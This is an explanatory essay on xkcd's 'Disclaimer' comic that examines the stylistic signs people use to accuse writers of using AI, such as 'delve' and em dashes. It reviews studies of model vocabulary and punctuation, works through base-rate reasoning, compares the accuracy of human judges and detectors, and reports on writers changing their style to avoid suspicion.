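"Disclaimer" (#3126) came out in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when people on forums had started accusing each other of using it. Its title text is a reply to such an accusation. Someone has claimed that no human would answer a thread about Tom Bombadil with hundreds of words of edited text, including formatting, "fancy punctuation" and two uses of "delve." The reply ends, "Unfortunately for both of us, you are wrong."

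Tom Bombadil is a merry forest dweller in *The Lord of the Rings*. Tolkien never explained what kind of being he is, so fans have argued about it for decades, often at length. "Delve" also suits the topic, since Tolkien's dwarves delve in the old sense of digging. In an earlier xkcd comic, Gandalf says that the dwarves of Moria "delved too greedily" and too deep, but their problem is that they couldn't get out of the hole, not that they woke a monster.

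The joke would have made little sense before ChatGPT. In 2007, readers would have assumed that a long, careful post about Bombadil came from a fan with spare time, because no chatbot could have written it. *The social contract of writing* points out that readers also used to presume a text had taken more work to write than to read. Now that anyone can get hundreds of formatted words by typing one request, the same signs of care can make readers suspect that a chatbot wrote the post.

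In the title text, Munroe mocks the accuser's reasoning rather than the way chatbots write. The accuser infers that no human would do what chatbots often do, and one enthusiastic fan is enough to disprove that. This is unfortunate for the writer too, who has to admit to being the sort of person who does these things. Unlike the examiner in #329, who was no longer sure that he was human, this writer is sure but can offer only his word as evidence.

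### Where the signs come from

Some of the best evidence about "delve" comes from biomedical abstracts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted the words in 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They predicted how many 2024 abstracts would contain each word by extending its trend from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and "underscores" in nearly 14 times as many.

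By their criteria, 454 words were unusually common in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. Almost all the pandemic words were tied to subject matter, such as "remdesivir," while almost all the 2024 words were stylistic, and most were verbs.

Kobak and colleagues used these words to estimate how many abstracts language models had processed. "Potential," for example, appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted. If language models caused the whole increase, they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words gave a minimum of 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. The average, 13.5%, is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

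The estimate was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues caution that native speakers may use models just as much but be better at removing unnatural words. People may also have picked up the words from reading AI text, though the researchers expect that effect to be much smaller. Their method can't identify which individual abstracts were written with a model's help.

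Still, a ratio of 28 means that the earlier trend accounts for only about one in 28 of the 2024 abstracts with "delves". The word is therefore fairly strong evidence of a language model in a medical abstract, but it is also rare. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, found "delve" in 0.13% of abstracts on the medical preprint site medRxiv after ChatGPT's release, up from 0.01%. The ratio also doesn't apply to a Tolkien forum, where people had their own reasons to use the word.

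Many readers took "fancy punctuation" to include the em dash, the long dash that has no key on a standard keyboard. *Unmasking Techno Sophists*, from the security firm NCC Group, calls it an easily recognizable sign of AI "with a low false positive rate," meaning it rarely leads readers to accuse a human of using AI. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. In a second round, the instructions ruled out headings, lists and other formatting but didn't mention dashes.

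| Em dashes per 1,000 words | No style instructions | Formatting ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 on average | – |

The human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one person used em dashes more often than any of the models did. Eight published essays are a small sample, and their writers probably use more dashes than people on forums do. But the range shows that the false positive rate depends heavily on who is writing.

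Nobody has established why some models use so many em dashes. Freeburg argues that the habit spreads to their prose from Markdown, a simple way of formatting web text in which dashes mark lists and breaks. Models are trained on a lot of Markdown. Sean Goedecke, whom Freeburg cites, suggests that the habit comes from 19th-century books. A third possibility is that the people who rate models' answers during training like prose that sounds educated.

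There is little direct evidence for the Markdown theory. A version of Llama trained only to predict text produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the version with Meta's further training produced none. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test because it can explain either a high rate or a low one. Still, the large differences between companies' models suggest that later training strongly affects em dash use.

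Em dashes have also become more common in writing that people publish under their own names. Czuma found at least one in the discussion sections of about 4% of medRxiv preprints through 2023, 8% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Only 32% of the 2025 preprints whose authors declared using AI had one there, compared with 20% of the rest, though some of those authors had probably used AI without declaring it.

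In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) examined 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. The share containing an em dash between words, with no spaces around it, rose from about 13% in 2021 to 2023 to 24.8% in 2025. It also rose among offices present throughout, so new members don't explain the whole rise, though new staff might explain part of it. Czuma treats the result as exploratory because the study failed one of the data checks set in advance.

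### What the signs prove about one writer

An example with invented numbers shows how far such signs can go. Suppose that AI wrote 20% of the long posts on a forum, that 60% of the AI posts show the signs, and that 5% of the human posts do. Of 1,000 posts, 200 are by AI and 120 of those show the signs. The other 800 are by humans, and 40 of those show them. A post with the signs is therefore AI-written with probability

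120 / (120 + 40) = 75%

Now take a writer who likes semicolons, headings and the word "delve," and who shows the signs in 60% of posts written without any help. If this person is as likely as anyone else to use AI, the calculation for 1,000 such posts is

120 / (120 + 480) = 20%

This is the same 20% that a reader should have started with, because the signs are equally common in this person's own writing and in AI writing, so seeing them should not change the reader's estimate. A reader who doesn't know the writer's habits has good reason to estimate 75%, but will be badly wrong about this writer.

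The mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same people, so signs that are informative on average can still be unfair to them. If writers like this one produced all 40 of the human posts with the signs, they would have written only about 67 of the 800 human posts, and the other human writers would never come under suspicion.

The answer also depends on how common AI writing is in a given place. Marketoonist's *The AI Scarlet Letter* reports an estimate by Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, that AI wrote 41% of long LinkedIn posts in full. At that rate, the 75% in the example rises to 89%. If AI wrote only 2% of the long posts in a Tolkien forum, the 75% would fall to about 20%, even for a stranger.

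### How well people and detectors do

Some people are very good at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half written by language models given the same titles. Four people who didn't use language models for writing did little better than chance on the first 60 articles, although they were confident. Five who often used the models for writing did far better. They went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

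The first group took any "fancy" or uncommon word as a sign of AI, and often a neutral tone as well. This is close to the accuser's mistake in "Disclaimer." The experienced judges knew which words the models overused, but relying on that knowledge was still risky. The judge who relied most on vocabulary wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles, the worst rate of the five. Another missed every article that OpenAI's o1-pro wrote under instructions to write more like a human.

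The last column below applies the 20% from the forum example to each result. *Reimagining pharmacology education* gives the figure for OpenAI's classifier, which the company launched in January 2023 and withdrew within six months.

| Judge or detector | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Chance that flagged text is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't write with AI | 57% | 52% | 22% |
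| Frequent users, judging alone | 93% | 3% | 88% |
| Pangram | 98% | 2% | 92% |
| GPTZero | 85% | 0.7% | 97% |
| OpenAI's withdrawn classifier | 26% | 9% | 42% |

The rows for people cover only the first 60 articles, while those for Pangram and GPTZero cover all 300. GPTZero wrongly flagged one of the 150 human articles and Pangram three, so the test can't show which is safer for human writers. GPTZero caught fewer than half of the o1-pro articles written to seem human. The human articles were all professional journalism, which may be easier to tell from AI writing than forum posts are.

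Other human judges have done much worse. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters recognized only five of 30 human-written texts as human. They called 13 AI and 12 a mixture.

Detectors can also be unfair to whole groups. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested some of them on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) dates the essays to 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Freeburg cites their conclusion that the detectors were biased against non-native writers.

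Newer work looks for signs other than punctuation and vocabulary. *StoryScope*, from April 2026, separates AI fiction from human fiction by how the stories are built. The AI stories tended to over-explain their themes and have tidy, single-threaded plots. Software can find evidence that people miss, as GPTZero did in the Turing-test transcripts, but a tidy plot doesn't prove that AI wrote a story, because people can write tidy plots too.

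A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company builds into its model's output, so detecting one doesn't depend on guesses about style. According to Marketoonist, Anthropic has announced that it will watermark Claude's text, even when Claude has only proofread someone's writing. The watermark would show that the text had passed through Claude, but not who wrote it.

### Readers who changed their style

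Many people who discussed "Disclaimer" on Lemmy, a network of forums, recognized themselves in it. One was sorry to hear that semicolons, which they had always liked, were now a sign of AI. Another, who knew when to use a semicolon and when to use an em dash, wrote, "I no longer feel special; it feels wrong." A third hoped that their imperfect English would be enough to protect them from suspicion.

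Some writers have changed how they write. McGill University's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* describes how its writer stopped using consecutive sentences of more than 20 words, because detectors treat predictable wording and even sentence lengths as signs of AI. Newser's *AI Is Stealing Our Em Dashes* (2025) reports that an editor told the journalist James Shackell to remove all his em dashes because "people assume that means it's written by AI." *Dine 'n em-dash* (2026) describes an editor's choice between replacing a dash that works well with a comma and letting suspicious readers think a machine wrote the piece.

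Others refused, including Phillips, who called the em dash "the most human punctuation mark there is" in *Stop AI-Shaming Our Precious, Kindly Em Dashes—Please*, published the same month as the comic.

Writers who give up the em dash protect themselves from suspicion but make those who keep it more likely to be suspected. In the forum example, if the share of human posts with the signs fell from 5% to 2%, the probability that a post with the signs was AI-written would rise from 75% to 88%. Changes in the models can have the opposite effect. GPT-5.4 used far fewer em dashes than GPT-4.1, and if models stop using them, the dash will no longer help identify AI writing.

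In a second Lemmy thread about xkcd's *Disclaimer*, one reader suggested swearing a lot as a way to prove that you are human. Someone replied, "That is an excellent point!" They then warned that some models do swear, listed in bullet points the conversations in which swearing might be inappropriate, and asked whether they could help with anything else. At the bottom they added in parentheses, "This was genuinely written by me."
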